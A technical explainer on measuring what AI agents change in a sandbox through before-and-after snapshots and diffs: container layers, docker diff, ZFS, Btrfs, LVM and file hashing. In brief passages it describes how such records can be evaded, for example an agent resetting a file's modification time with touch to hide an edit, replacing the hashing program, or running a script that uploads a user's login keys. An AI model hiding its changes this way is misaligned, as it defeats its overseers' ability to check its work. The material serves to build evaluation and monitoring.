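# Recording what a software agent changed: snapshots and diffs of files, processes, databases and packages

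## What a before-and-after comparison records

A before-and-after comparison is a way to find out what a software agent changed on a computer. An instrument saves a snapshot of the agent's surroundings before the agent starts work and another afterwards, then produces a diff, which is a list of the differences between them. Malware analysts were using this method long before language-model agents existed, comparing a hard drive from before an infection with the same drive after it. *A general strategy for differential forensic analysis* (Garfinkel, Nelson and Young, 2012) describes the general procedure behind that practice and several others like it. Researchers who study agents apply the procedure to files, running processes, database rows and installed packages.

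### Agents, turns and sandboxes

A language-model agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's proposed actions. In each turn, the model proposes one or more actions, such as a shell command, a file edit or a call to a service, and the harness runs them and returns the results. The model then proposes the next step. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as the common pattern of commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex and of open-source ones such as OpenHands. Long tasks take many turns. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports an expected 117 turns per task on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

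Agents under study usually work in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files, shell and processes. The sandbox protects the host computer from the agent's mistakes. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) also use its boundary to decide which local files and processes belong in a snapshot. But an agent can also change things outside the sandbox, such as a calendar or a customer database on someone else's server. Guo and colleagues therefore divide the environment state, meaning everything in the agent's surroundings that its actions can alter, into local state inside the sandbox and remote state that outside services hold.

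In some set-ups the harness also runs inside the sandbox, and its memory changes at almost every turn. Wu and colleagues therefore leave the agent's process out of their tracking.

### What a transcript leaves out

Harnesses already keep a transcript of the model's outputs, the commands and the replies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes this transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent can end its transcript with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

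A transcript can be incomplete even when every line in it is true. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's private login keys and uploads them. The transcript contains only the command that ran the script, not the files the script read or the host it contacted. A reader can infer little from the command's wording, because a line that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script rewrites files, starts a long-lived process or only prints a message. A command's effects also depend on the state of the system when it runs. For example, a command that installs a package changes little if the package is already there.

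Bühler and colleagues respond by logging operations as they happen, which produces an event trace. A before-and-after comparison records the result but not the operations that produced it. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, argue for grading agents by such comparisons. Benchmarks that match an agent's calls against an expected sequence penalise agents that reach the goal another way, and a matching sequence does not guarantee that the intended change took place. Pysklo and colleagues also object to checks that look only at the target. For example, a check that looks only for a refund passes an agent that issued the refund but also deleted another customer's order. Their benchmark compares the full state and applies a closed-world check, which fails a run over any change that is neither expected nor explicitly ignored in the task definition.

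### The scheme in symbols

Let S0 be the complete environment state before the agent acts, and S1 the complete state afterwards. No instrument saves all of either. It saves a part, P(S), and P is its capture scope. The record is then

Diff(P(S0), P(S1)).

In many instruments P(S) amounts to a table that pairs names with values: file paths with contents, process numbers with programs, primary keys with database rows. The diff of two such tables has three parts:

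- **added**: names in P(S1) that are not in P(S0);
- **removed**: names in P(S0) that are not in P(S1);
- **changed**: names in both, with different values.

Garfinkel and colleagues express nearly the same idea with the formula F(B) − F(A), where A is the baseline image, B is the final image and F extracts features. A feature is any item the examiner chooses to compare, such as a line of text, an email address or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). The choice affects the diff. If an examiner compares two lists of file paths, a renamed file appears as one deletion and one creation, while searching by hash finds the same contents under a new name.

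P often follows from how a tool was built, without anyone choosing it deliberately. Subversion, a version-control program, tracks the names and contents of files but by default not their modification dates, because dates did not matter for managing source code. Unison, which keeps two copies of a directory in step, ignores how files are scattered across the disk, because the standard file interface does not expose that. These examples from Garfinkel and colleagues apply directly to agent research, because researchers who use an existing tool also adopt its P.

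The comparison assumes that each snapshot shows a single moment. If an instrument saves the files at noon and the database a minute later, while programs write to both, the snapshot can show a combined state that never existed. Guo and colleagues raise this problem for local and remote state and take their snapshots between tool calls. Background processes can keep writing between calls, so an instrument may also have to pause them.

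### An invented example

Suppose that a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a small web shop. This case is invented. The source code sits in `/app` under git, the usual version-control program, and the shop keeps its data in an SQLite database, a single file at `/var/lib/shop/shop.db`. During the run the agent does six things:

1. It edits `/app/cart.py` and deletes `/app/old_cart.py`.
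2. It upgrades a Python package, `pricelib`, from version 1.4 to 1.5.
3. It starts a development server on port 8000 and leaves it running.
4. It changes the price in one row of the `products` table and adds another row.
5. It writes a temporary file, `/tmp/trace.log`, and removes it.
6. It sends a request to an outside payment service, which creates a test payment there.

How much of this reaches the record depends on P.

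| Capture scope P | Which of the agent's changes the diff lists |
|---|---|
| Source files under git | The edited file and the deleted file |
| All files in the sandbox | Those two, the files of the upgraded package, and `shop.db` as one changed file |
| All files and running processes | The same, and the development server |
| Rows of the shop's database | The changed row and the added row |

The temporary file and the test payment are in none of these diffs.

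### How a change escapes the record

A diff lists an item that the agent altered only if the snapshots cover that item and its saved value at the end of the run differs from its saved value at the start. The diff can therefore miss a change because the snapshots don't cover it, or because something reversed it before the second snapshot.

P does not include the test payment, which exists only on the payment company's server. A comparison can also miss a change when P covers the item but not the property that changed. For example, an instrument that saves only file names and sizes misses an edit that replaces one digit with another.

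An experiment in *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) shows that a record with a narrow scope can miss progress an agent needs. Graviet and Shah built a repair task in which the agent's progress depended on an SQLite database outside the git repository. They froze the sandbox partway through and gave new agents the same remaining budget and one of three starting points. Agents solved the task in none of five attempts from the original state, none of five from the saved git diff, and four of five from the full snapshot. This was a single task designed to have this property, but the git diff clearly failed because it did not contain the database. On another task, where most of the useful progress was in source files, agents that started from a git diff or from replayed commands succeeded on all four seeds.

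The temporary file does not appear in the diff for a different reason. P may cover `/tmp` completely, but the file is absent from both snapshots, so the only difference is perhaps the directory's modification time. A diff records the net change between two snapshots and omits anything done and undone between them.

Some engineers want a comparison to leave out short-lived changes. Shells start a brief process for almost every command, and many tools create temporary files and delete them within the same turn. Wu and colleagues define change as net change because otherwise nearly every turn would appear to have altered something. SysAnalyzer, a malware analysis tool from Sandsprite, compares two snapshots of a Windows system to filter out passing events. It also offers live loggers, including one for network traffic, to make up for what the snapshots miss.

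Widening P captures more kinds of change, but the comparison still misses any change undone before the second snapshot. An extra snapshot during the run can catch such a change if it happens to be taken while the temporary file exists. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that any series of snapshots reduces to comparisons between neighbouring pairs, so adding snapshots shortens the intervals without changing the method.

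An empty diff shows only that the two snapshots, P(S0) and P(S1), are equal. Even a full diff doesn't record the order of changes or how many times a file changed, so a file that the agent rewrote five times looks the same as one it rewrote once. The diff also doesn't identify what made each change, so changes made by a scheduled system job appear alongside the agent's.

### Copy-on-write

Copying everything for each snapshot is slow and doubles the storage, so many snapshot tools use copy-on-write. They keep old data in place and write changes elsewhere, which lets versions share unchanged data.

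A snapshot can be taken by copying only the index that records where each block of data is stored. When a block is later changed, the system writes the new version to a new location and updates the current index. The snapshot's index still points to the old version, and both indexes point to the same stored copy of every unchanged block. After one change, the extra storage needed is one copy of the index and one block. Comparing the two indexes shows which block changed without reading the data itself.

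Copy-on-write helps with recording changes as well as saving space, because the system has to keep track of what it wrote elsewhere, and that record already contains most of the information needed for a diff.

*TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes a sandbox in which several branches of an agent's work share one set of unmodified files. When a branch first writes to a file, the system makes a private copy and redirects that branch's later accesses to it. Git's worktree feature, a common way of separating parallel coding agents, duplicates the whole working tree, including files that no agent will use.

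Some copy-on-write systems copy a whole file at the first write, while others copy only the affected disk blocks. In the shop example, a system that copies whole files records that `shop.db` has a new version, and the entry is the same whether two rows changed or ten thousand. Copy-on-write also records writes that don't change a file's contents. If a program rewrites a file with the contents it already had, the system can still store a new copy, and the recording tool must compare the contents to drop the false entry.

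### Snapshots for recovery and for measurement

Much of the recent engineering in this area aims to restore an earlier state rather than to record what changed. A sandbox may crash late in a long task, a cloud provider may reclaim the machine at short notice, or a user may want to undo a deletion. Saved states are also used for search. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes an agent that has installed a web application's dependencies, started its servers and reproduced a bug, and is about to try several fixes from that point. Each attempt may replace packages, restart processes or alter the database, so each needs its own copy of that state. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes operating-system support for this pattern, in which an agent pursues several paths in separate copy-on-write workspaces and keeps the first that succeeds. Some reinforcement learning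 methods also branch many training runs from one intermediate state.

An agent that can return to a saved state does not always benefit from doing so. On five Terminal-Bench tasks with equal token budgets, Graviet and Shah's agents succeeded in 17 of 25 runs when they started afresh and in 6 of 25 when they branched from saved snapshots, partly because the snapshots preserved the agents' mistakes along with their progress.

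A snapshot for recovery has to contain everything that later commands depend on. Wu and colleagues took 50 tasks that an agent had solved, injected one failure at a random point in each, and resumed from different amounts of saved state. Replaying the recorded actions succeeded on 6% of the tasks when only the conversation was restored, and on 48% when the files were restored too. A live model, which could try to repair what was missing, succeeded on 28% and 34% respectively. The remaining failures came from not restoring the memory of running processes. A snapshot complete enough to restart those processes is called a checkpoint. DAPLab notes that saving a container's files as a new image does not create a checkpoint, because it drops running services, background jobs and the context of the open shell.

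Measuring changes requires different information from restoring them. A list of file paths and hashes is enough to detect every file whose contents changed, but not to restore any of them. A memory image can restart the shop's development server exactly where it stopped, but comparing two images yields many changed memory pages with no labels to explain them. Garfinkel and colleagues observed in 2012 that forensic analysts use differencing to understand what process produced the changes, and seldom to build identical copies, so they need features a person can interpret. Ji and colleagues' benchmark also requires interpretable features, since it compares the changes in files and services, together with command logs, against a set of objects that the agent should change and a set that must stay untouched.

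Researchers who use recovery tools to measure agents inherit design decisions made for recovery. Crab, built by Wu and colleagues, ignores temporary files that are gone by the time it checks, because no later command can depend on them. But someone checking whether the agent briefly wrote a password to disk would need those files.

Preparing to undo changes sometimes produces a better record than a snapshot could. Planarian cannot take a snapshot of an outside service, so it passes the agent's requests through an intermediary and stores, for each supported operation, an action that would undo it. For a database, it keeps the original values of the rows the agent overwrites, which amounts to a record of the change. The record covers only requests that go through the intermediary, so if the agent in the shop example reached the payment service from its own script, the test payment would not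 appear there either.

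## Container layers as a record of file changes

Many agent sandboxes are containers, which store the agent's file changes separately from the files it started with. A container starts from an image, a read-only bundle of files that might include a small Linux system, a Python installation and a project's source code. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, leaves the image unchanged and puts whatever a process writes to the container's own file system in a separate directory, the writable layer. An evaluator who keeps the image therefore has a "before" state for these files without taking a snapshot, and the writable layer is close to a diff.

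### How OverlayFS stacks the layers

On Linux, Docker normally builds the container's file system with OverlayFS, a kernel feature that presents several directories as one. In *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the kernel documentation, Brown describes an upper directory, which is normally writable, and one or more lower directories, which need not be writable. An image usually has several layers. According to Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver*, each image layer becomes a lower directory and the container's writable layer becomes the upper one. Many containers can share lower directories, but each needs its own upper directory. Processes in the container see only the merged directory.

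Suppose the image for the web shop in the running example contains `/app/cart.py` and `/app/old_cart.py`. When a process opens `cart.py` to read it, OverlayFS uses the copy in the highest layer that has one. At first only the image has a copy, so OverlayFS reads it from there and adds nothing to the writable layer. OverlayFS doesn't even update the last-access time of a file in a lower layer, so the writable layer can't be used to find out what the agent read. When a directory exists in several layers, OverlayFS merges their lists of names, so `/app` shows the files from all of them.

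The first time a process opens `cart.py` for writing, OverlayFS performs a copy-up:

1. It makes sure that `/app` exists in the upper directory, creating it and any missing parents.
2. It creates `cart.py` there with the same owner, permissions and modification time as the original.
3. It copies the contents.
4. It copies the extended attributes, which are extra labels that a file system can attach to a file.

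The process gets access to the new copy only after this. Later writes go straight to it, and the image's version stays unchanged but hidden underneath.

OverlayFS can't remove `old_cart.py` from a read-only image, so it marks the deletion by putting a whiteout in the upper directory under the same name. The whiteout is a character device with the number 0/0, and OverlayFS hides both it and any lower file that shares its name. A file that the agent created has no lower version to hide, so deleting it removes it from the writable layer. In the example, deleting `/tmp/trace.log` leaves behind at most a copied-up `/tmp` directory.

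OverlayFS records a replaced directory with an opaque marker instead of a whiteout. Suppose an agent deletes `/app/static`, which came with the image, and makes a new directory of the same name. An ordinary merge would show the old files again, so OverlayFS marks the new directory as opaque by setting the extended attribute `trusted.overlay.opaque` to `y`. It then ignores any lower directory of that name. An opaque directory stays visible in the container, so a directory that is deleted and not replaced needs a whiteout, although Docker's page describes the opaque marker as the result of deleting a directory.

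Renaming a directory from the image can produce a large record. By default, OverlayFS returns the error used for moves between two disks. The `mv` command then copies the whole tree to the new name and deletes the old one, so renaming a directory of 5,000 files puts 5,000 copies in the writable layer. With the optional `redirect_dir` setting, OverlayFS copies only the directory itself into the writable layer and stores a pointer to its original location.

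### The listing from docker diff

Few people need to read these markers themselves. The command `docker diff`, followed by a container's name, prints the paths that differ from the image, each with a letter: A for added, C for changed and D for deleted. For the first action in the running example, in which the agent edits one source file and deletes another, the listing contains three lines:

```
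C /app
C /app/cart.py
D /app/old_cart.py
```

The listing doesn't include the changed lines of code. To recover them, an evaluator has to add the old version of the file, which is still in the image. If the agent's container has the name `shop-run` and came from the image `shop-image`, these commands extract both versions and compare them:

```
docker create --name shop-base shop-image
docker cp shop-base:/app/cart.py old.py
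docker cp shop-run:/app/cart.py new.py
diff -u old.py new.py
```

The result might include this pair of invented lines:

```
-    return sum(i.price for i in items)
+    return sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in items)
```

The text of the deleted `old_cart.py` is also still in the image, and the second command retrieves it if the path is changed to that file's. All this requires the exact image that the container came from. A name such as `shop-image:latest` can point to a newer build a week later, so the evaluator should save the image's ID along with the listing.

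### How Docker computes the listing

Docker used to list changes by reading the writable layer directly and reporting each whiteout as a deletion (D). In *Update overlay2 to use naive diff for changes*, McGowan removed that code because it mishandled opaque directories. It treated them as deletions, so a directory that had been deleted and recreated was marked D although it still existed. An opaque marker also hides everything the image had in that directory, and only the image contains the hidden names, so the layer alone is not enough to list the changes. BuildKit, Docker's program for building images, does work from the upper directory, but according to the documentation for its *package overlay*, it needs a second mounted view, without whiteouts, to work out the changes under opaque directories.

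McGowan's replacement compares two complete directory trees, the container's merged view and the image. It changed overlay2, which was Docker's default storage driver for years. Docker replaced overlay2 with the containerd image store as the default for new installations in Engine 29.0, released on 10 November 2025 (Docker, 2026). Upgraded installations keep overlay2 until their owners switch them over. `docker info` shows which one is in use.

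The containerd version of `docker diff` also compares trees. According to Debian's copy of *image_changes.go* from the Docker 28.5.2 source code, Docker looks up the image state from which the container started, mounts it read-only in a temporary location, mounts the container's own file system, and passes both to a comparison routine. So with either storage system, `docker diff` compares two states, as in the formula Diff(P(S0), P(S1)). The contents of the writable layer are a separate record that can differ from the result of this comparison.

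An evaluator can find the layer itself from the host by running `mount`, which prints the path of each container's upper directory after `upperdir`. With containerd storage on a standard Linux installation, the layers are under `/var/lib/containerd`. Stopping the container first and only reading the files is safest, because OverlayFS's behaviour is undefined if anyone modifies a layer while it is in use, according to the kernel documentation. Mounting a live layer a second time is also a mistake. `docker diff` used to do this, and a test for a fix by the developer vvoland (2023) showed that it triggered a kernel warning about the second mount. The fix made the command reuse the container's existing mount.

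### Choosing the baseline with docker commit

Docker counts changes from the creation of the container, which may be well before the agent's first turn. Docker's sample listing for a container running the nginx web server has 19 lines, which look like the ordinary results of starting the server. They cover device files, a process ID file, temporary directories and two additions to the log directory. If an agent then started work in that container, its record would already include all 19 lines.

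An early baseline causes worse problems when the harness copies the project into a running container. `/app/cart.py` then appears as added, and the image has no old version to compare it with. The deletion of `old_cart.py` is not recorded, because the file was both copied in and deleted after the baseline.

The command `docker commit` solves this by saving a container's current files as a new image, in which the contents of the writable layer become another read-only layer. The evaluator runs all the setup, commits the result, and starts the agent in a fresh container from the new image. The listing then covers only changes made during the agent's run and any the fresh container makes as it starts.

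A second commit after the run preserves the end state, which would otherwise be lost when the container and its writable layer are deleted. When Docker exports a layer as an archive, it replaces each deleted file's whiteout with an empty file whose name starts with `.wh.`, so the whiteout for `old_cart.py` becomes `.wh.old_cart.py`. If the container is still running, `docker pause` keeps its files from changing during a comparison.

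### False entries and missed changes

OverlayFS copies a file into the writable layer (a copy-up) as soon as a process opens it with write access, before it can determine whether the process will modify the data. Brown acknowledges that the copy is unnecessary if the process never does. The writable layer then contains a file identical to the one in the image. Changing a file's permissions or creating a hard link (a second name for the same file) also triggers a copy-up, even though the contents stay the same. Treating every file in the layer as one the agent edited will therefore overcount the edits.

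The `docker diff` command removes some of these false entries. Its comparison routine, in Debian's *changes.go*, checks each file's permissions, owner, group, size, modification time and a few rarer metadata properties. Copy-up preserves all of these, so a file that a process opened but didn't change doesn't appear in the listing. Neither does a file whose permissions the agent changed and then changed back, although its copy remains in the layer.

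But the routine never reads the contents of the files. If a program rewrites a file with the same bytes, the routine still marks it C because its modification time is new. The routine can also miss a real change, which is more serious for an evaluator. According to a comment in the code, the method fails if a program hides a change by setting the modification time back. An agent could do that with a single `touch` command after an edit that keeps the file's length the same. It could also happen by accident, since some build tools give every file the same fixed date to make their output reproducible. Comparing hashes of the contents avoids both errors.

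Linux also keeps a change time for each file, which programs can't set to a value of their choice and which would expose the trick. Docker's developers left it out of the comparison. A commit message in Co-op Cloud's *archive.ChagesDir()*, a mirror of Docker's code history, explains that copying a file always gives it a new change time. If the routine compared change times, it would again list every unnecessary copy-up.

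| What the agent does to a file from the image | In the writable layer | In `docker diff` |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Edits it | Full copy | C |
| Opens it for writing but writes nothing | Full copy | Nothing |
| Changes its permissions | Full copy | C |
| Rewrites it with identical contents | Full copy | C |
| Edits it, keeping the length, and resets the modification time | Full copy | Nothing |
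| Deletes it | Whiteout | D |

A directory can also be listed as changed when only its contents have changed. Adding a file to `/etc` changes the modification time of `/etc`, and Docker once listed the directory for that reason alone. In *pkg/archive*, Batts made the comparison ignore modification times on directories. The current routine still lists every directory that contains a change, up to the root, because Docker needs those entries to save and restore permissions properly. The edit to the shop's database therefore produces four lines, for `/var`, `/var/lib`, `/var/lib/shop` and `shop.db`. If an agent had changed the permissions of `/var/lib/shop`, that directory would be marked with the same C, and the two cases could be distinguished only by checking the permissions themselves.

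Deletions have the reverse problem. The routine lists a deleted directory without its contents, so removing an empty folder and removing a folder of 500 customer invoices each add one D line. An evaluator who counts lines will take them for equally large changes. Listing the files in a fresh container from the same image recovers the 500 names.

Workarounds for OverlayFS can create false entries too. A program that opened a file for reading before the copy-up keeps reading the image's version, while a program that opens it for writing gets the new copy. This causes problems for yum, a package manager on Red Hat systems. For some older versions, Docker suggests running `touch` on every file of the package database before installing packages. This also gives all of those files a new modification time, so they appear as changed even if the installation then fails.

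### Large files and optional settings

Copy-up works on whole files. If the agent changes one byte in a 200 MB file, OverlayFS copies all 200 MB into the writable layer, and `docker diff` lists the file as changed (`C`). The layer's size is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent changed, and the listing doesn't measure it at all. The actual changes are often far smaller than the layer. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured an agent repairing code by searching through alternative fixes, and found that each step changed about 0.005% of the sandbox's file data on average.

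Dong and colleagues use block sharing to reduce the time and disk space that copy-up takes. Their sandbox, which also switches layers during a run, keeps its files on XFS, a Linux file system that can apply copy-on-write to single disk blocks, so a one-byte edit takes up only the space of the block it changes. The record is no more detailed, because the layer still contains a complete file under that name and the listing still has one C.

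Another setting, metadata-only copy-up or `metacopy`, makes the record more precise. When a file's permissions or owner change, OverlayFS copies only the metadata into the upper directory and adds an attribute to show that the data is still in a lower layer. It copies the data later if a process opens the file for writing. While the attribute is there, an evaluator knows that the contents are unchanged from the image. However, a tool that reads the upper directory and ignores the attribute will misread the file, because the copy there has no data in it. The setting also doesn't help with files that a program opens for writing but doesn't change, since opening them triggers the full copy.

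### What lies outside the layer

A container's directory tree usually contains other file systems besides the overlay. Linux attaches each of them at some path, and anything that a process writes below that path goes to the attached file system and never reaches the writable layer. Four kinds are common:

- **Volumes** are storage areas that Docker manages and that outlive the container. Docker recommends them for programs that write heavily, such as databases, precisely because they bypass the layered storage.
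- **Host directories** are folders on the host computer that the container can use directly. Developers often attach their source code this way.
- **In-memory file systems** keep their files in RAM and lose them when the container stops. `/dev/shm` is one by default, and some harnesses use one for `/tmp`.
- **Kernel interfaces** such as `/proc` and `/sys` look like files but give access to running processes and system settings. A write to one of them can change how the kernel behaves without storing a file anywhere.

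If the developer in the example had attached `/app` from the host, `docker diff` would list neither the edit to `cart.py` nor the deletion of `old_cart.py`. If the database were on a volume, `shop.db` would also be missing. The listing could then be empty even if the agent had rewritten the whole project. Docker itself attaches `/etc/hosts`, `/etc/hostname` and `/etc/resolv.conf` from the host to ordinary containers, so `docker diff` also omits an agent's edit to `/etc/hosts` that redirects a web address to another machine.

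`docker commit` has the same limits as the listing. It saves the container's own layers, so a container started from the saved image lacks the contents of the original container's volumes.

An evaluator should first check what is mounted in the container, either by running `docker inspect` on the host or by reading `/proc/self/mountinfo` in the container. The simplest remedy is to mount nothing that the agent can write to and to copy the data into the image instead, where OverlayFS will record changes to it.

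Where a volume has to stay, the evaluator can copy it before and after the run and compare the copies, or put an overlay of its own on top of it. In the following commands, `/srv/shop-data` is the directory that holds the shop's data on the host:

```
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/srv/shop-data,upperdir=/rec/upper,workdir=/rec/work \
  /rec/merged
docker run -v /rec/merged:/var/lib/shop shop-image
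```

The agent works on the merged view, the original data stays unchanged, and `/rec/upper` collects the changed files and whiteouts. `/rec/work`, which OverlayFS uses internally, must be an empty directory on the same file system as `/rec/upper`. That file system must support extended attributes, which rules out NFS. No other program may write to `/srv/shop-data` during the run, because OverlayFS doesn't allow changes to a lower directory in use. The method therefore suits a volume that only the agent's container uses. If another service shares the volume, it won't have access to the agent's changes, and copying the volume before and after the run is better. `docker diff` doesn't cover the extra overlay, so the evaluator has to read `/rec/upper` directly and allow for unnecessary copy-ups.

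Files on in-memory file systems have to be copied before the container stops. `docker cp` can't read them, but `tar` can when run inside the container with `docker exec`.

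## File-system snapshots and content hashes

A container layer records only the changes made since the container was created, and it leaves out volumes. An evaluator who wants a new starting point at every turn, or a record that includes the volumes, can take snapshots of the storage underneath the container. ZFS and Btrfs are file systems with built-in snapshots. LVM, the Linux volume manager, works below the file system and takes snapshots of whole disk volumes. All three use copy-on-write, so a new snapshot takes up almost no space. On any file system, a program can instead read every file and store a hash of its contents.

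In the examples below, the shop's source code is in the host directory `app` and its database is in `data`. The evaluator has mounted these directories in the container as `/app` and `/var/lib/shop`.

### ZFS

A ZFS snapshot freezes one ZFS file system, including the names, contents, owners and permissions of its files. The evaluator takes one snapshot before the run and one after it, then compares them:

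```
zfs snapshot tank/shop@before
# the agent works
zfs snapshot tank/shop@after
zfs diff -F tank/shop@before tank/shop@after
```

For the shop, the output might look like this:

```
M    /    /tank/shop/app/
M    F    /tank/shop/app/cart.py
-    F    /tank/shop/app/old_cart.py
M    /    /tank/shop/data/
M    F    /tank/shop/data/shop.db
```

According to Debian's *zfs-diff.8* manual page (2022), `M` marks a modified path, `-` a removed one, `+` a created one and `R` a renamed one, which is shown with both its old and new names. The second column gives the type, here a directory or a regular file. The `data` directory is listed because SQLite normally creates a journal file next to the database while it writes and deletes the journal afterwards, though the journal itself is not listed.

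`M` covers every kind of modification, so the evaluator has to check the file to see whether its contents changed or only its permissions. ZFS makes each snapshot readable in the hidden directory `.zfs/snapshot`, so an ordinary `diff` can compare the two versions of `cart.py`. Renamed files need the same check, because the manual lists no separate code for a file that was both renamed and edited.

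A ZFS file system can contain others, and by default a comparison doesn't descend into them. Oracle's *Identifying ZFS Snapshot Differences (zfs diff)* gives the example of a new file system, `sales/logs`, added inside `sales`. The comparison shows the new file system on a single line and lists none of its files. Oracle's version of the command has an option for recursive comparison, but the synopsis in *zfs-diff.8* (2022), the manual page for the OpenZFS version used on Linux, doesn't include one. An evaluator using OpenZFS therefore has to compare each file system separately.

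### Btrfs

A Btrfs snapshot captures the state of a subvolume, which is a part of the file system with its own directory tree. Btrfs first writes any pending data from memory to disk. The snapshot is then instantaneous, according to Btrfs' *Subvolumes*, because Btrfs only copies the root of its metadata tree.

A snapshot of a subvolume leaves out any subvolumes nested inside it and has an empty directory in place of each. Some administrators rely on this and give `/var` its own subvolume, so that undoing a system upgrade doesn't also revert the logs and databases there. On such a machine, a snapshot of the root subvolume would not contain a database in `/var/lib/shop`.

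The comparison uses `btrfs send`, a command for copying snapshots to another disk. Given two read-only snapshots, it produces the instructions that would turn the first into the second. btrfs Wiki's *Design notes on Send/Receive* explains that the kernel compares the two metadata trees and writes instructions for the items that differ. Kaitai Struct's *btrfs_stream* describes the result as a binary diff and points to `btrfs receive --dump` for a readable version:

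```
btrfs subvolume snapshot -r /srv/shop /srv/before
# the agent works
btrfs subvolume snapshot -r /srv/shop /srv/after
btrfs send --no-data -p /srv/before /srv/after | btrfs receive --dump
```

The `--no-data` option leaves out the contents of files, which makes the command faster, and the manual page *btrfs-send(8)* recommends it for showing differences in metadata. Without identifiers and timestamps, the lines for the shop might be:

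```
unlink          app/old_cart.py
update_extent   app/cart.py     offset=0      len=4096
update_extent   data/shop.db    offset=8192   len=4096
```

A Btrfs send stream is more detailed than `zfs diff` because it gives the position and length of each changed range. Btrfs' *Send stream format* also lists separate instructions for renaming a file, changing its permissions, changing its owner and setting an extended attribute. Deleting a directory of 500 invoices produces an instruction for each invoice, because Btrfs can't remove a directory until it is empty. According to the design notes, this makes comparisons extremely slow when someone has deleted a large directory.

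Btrfs works out this output by comparing the two snapshots and orders it by inode number, the file system's internal number for each file, so the agent may have made the changes in a different order. It may have deleted `old_cart.py` last, for example. Btrfs also creates each new file under a temporary name such as `o-123-45678` and then renames it, so a count of rename instructions includes every new file.

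### LVM thin volumes

LVM divides disks into volumes, on which other software puts file systems. A thin volume takes its blocks from a shared pool as programs write to it. A snapshot of a thin volume is a second volume that at first refers to the same blocks. According to Debian's *lvmthin* manual, a long series of snapshots doesn't slow the volume down. But the pool can fill up, because it has to keep the old version of every block that the agent overwrites. The manual warns that a full pool may be damaged beyond repair.

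An LVM snapshot captures blocks without regard to files, so one taken in the middle of a write could contain a half-updated directory. Kabelac wrote on the linux-lvm mailing list (*Does LVM always do 'dm suspend' when lvcreating a thin snapshot?*, 2015) that LVM always suspends the original volume before taking a snapshot, so that the file system in the snapshot is consistent.

The `thin_delta` tool compares two thin volumes by checking which blocks they share. Thornber, in *[thin_delta] By default output a simpler format that ignores the data locations*, gives sample output, which begins:

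```
<same begin="0" length="1"/>
<different begin="1" length="4"/>
```

The output of `thin_delta` contains no file names. Renaming or deleting a file changes some blocks that hold directory data, and the output doesn't distinguish these changes from an edit to a source file. Thornber and Mauelshagen's manual page, *thin_delta(8)*, states that the volumes must not be changing during the comparison. To get a list of files, the evaluator has to mount both LVM snapshots and compare their directory trees with another tool.

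| | What a snapshot freezes | How to compare two | What the output lists | Renames | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFS | One file system, without those nested in it | `zfs diff` | Paths with a one-letter code | Yes, with both names | Yes |
| Btrfs | One subvolume, without those nested in it | `btrfs send -p` | Instructions, with changed ranges in each file | Yes, but new files also produce them | Yes, file by file |
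| LVM thin volume | All blocks of one volume | `thin_delta` | Ranges of blocks | No | No |

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, object that file-system snapshots cover only locations chosen in advance and mix the agent's changes with those of every other program. ZFS and Btrfs also store data in their own formats, so existing files have to be moved onto them first. This last objection is serious for a tool on a programmer's laptop but matters much less to an evaluator who builds each sandbox from scratch.

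### Hashing every file

The alternative is to walk the directory tree, hash every file and save the results as a manifest. Comparing two manifests shows which files appeared, disappeared or changed. Tripwire, which Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford wrote at Purdue University, did this for Unix administrators who wanted to know whether an intruder had altered their systems. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) presents it as a way to detect unauthorised or unexpected changes to files. Kim and Spafford released it on 2 November 1992, and thousands of sites were using it by February 1994, according to their second report (Kim and Spafford, 1994). Tripwire applied several hash functions to each file and also recorded permissions, links and sizes, according to the release notice (Kim and Spafford, 1994). It covered only the directories the administrator specified.

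Two commands are enough to make a simple manifest for the shop:

```
cd /srv/shop
find . -type f -print0 | sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum > /rec/before.txt
```

After the run, the evaluator makes `after.txt` in the same way and compares the two with `diff`. This manifest omits permissions, owners, empty directories and symbolic links, though `find` can print all of them. The manifest can't show what changed inside `cart.py` or be used to recover `old_cart.py`. It has to be stored where the agent can't write, and the hashing program should run outside the sandbox, since an agent with administrator rights could replace it.

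Files can change during a walk. If a background job moves `report.csv` from the database directory to `/app` after the program has finished with `/app` but before it reaches the file, the manifest omits the file, even though it existed throughout. If the job moves the file the other way, the manifest can list it twice. SQLite can keep recent changes in a second file beside the database, so a walk may also read the database as it was before a purchase and the second file as it was afterward.

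Pausing the container avoids this if no other program writes to the same files. The evaluator can also take a ZFS, Btrfs or LVM snapshot and walk the snapshot instead of the live files. Btrfs' documentation recommends this for backups, so that the files don't change while the backup program reads them.

### Comparing only size and modification time

Reading every file in a 20 GB sandbox at 500 MB a second takes 40 seconds each time, so many tools read a file only if its size or modification time differs from the previous record. Like `docker diff`, these tools miss an edit that keeps the file's length and resets its modification time.

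Coarse timestamps can also make the tool miss a change. File systems update timestamps in steps, often of a few milliseconds, but of two seconds on some older systems. If a program writes a file, the tool examines it, and the program rewrites it with the same length within the same step, both versions have the same size and timestamp.

Git checks a file's inode number and change time as well as its size and modification time, and it rereads any file whose timestamp is too recent to trust. Restic, a backup program, also checks the inode number and change time by default. These checks catch an edit that resets the modification time. An evaluator who needs certainty should still hash every file at the start and end of the run and rely on metadata alone only for the snapshots in between.

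### Hidden git repositories

Git already stores files by their hashes, and it can keep its history in one directory while it tracks files in another. Coding tools such as Cline and Gemini CLI have used this to save an agent's work in a hidden repository, separate from the project's own, so that the user can return to an earlier version. An evaluator can do the same:

```
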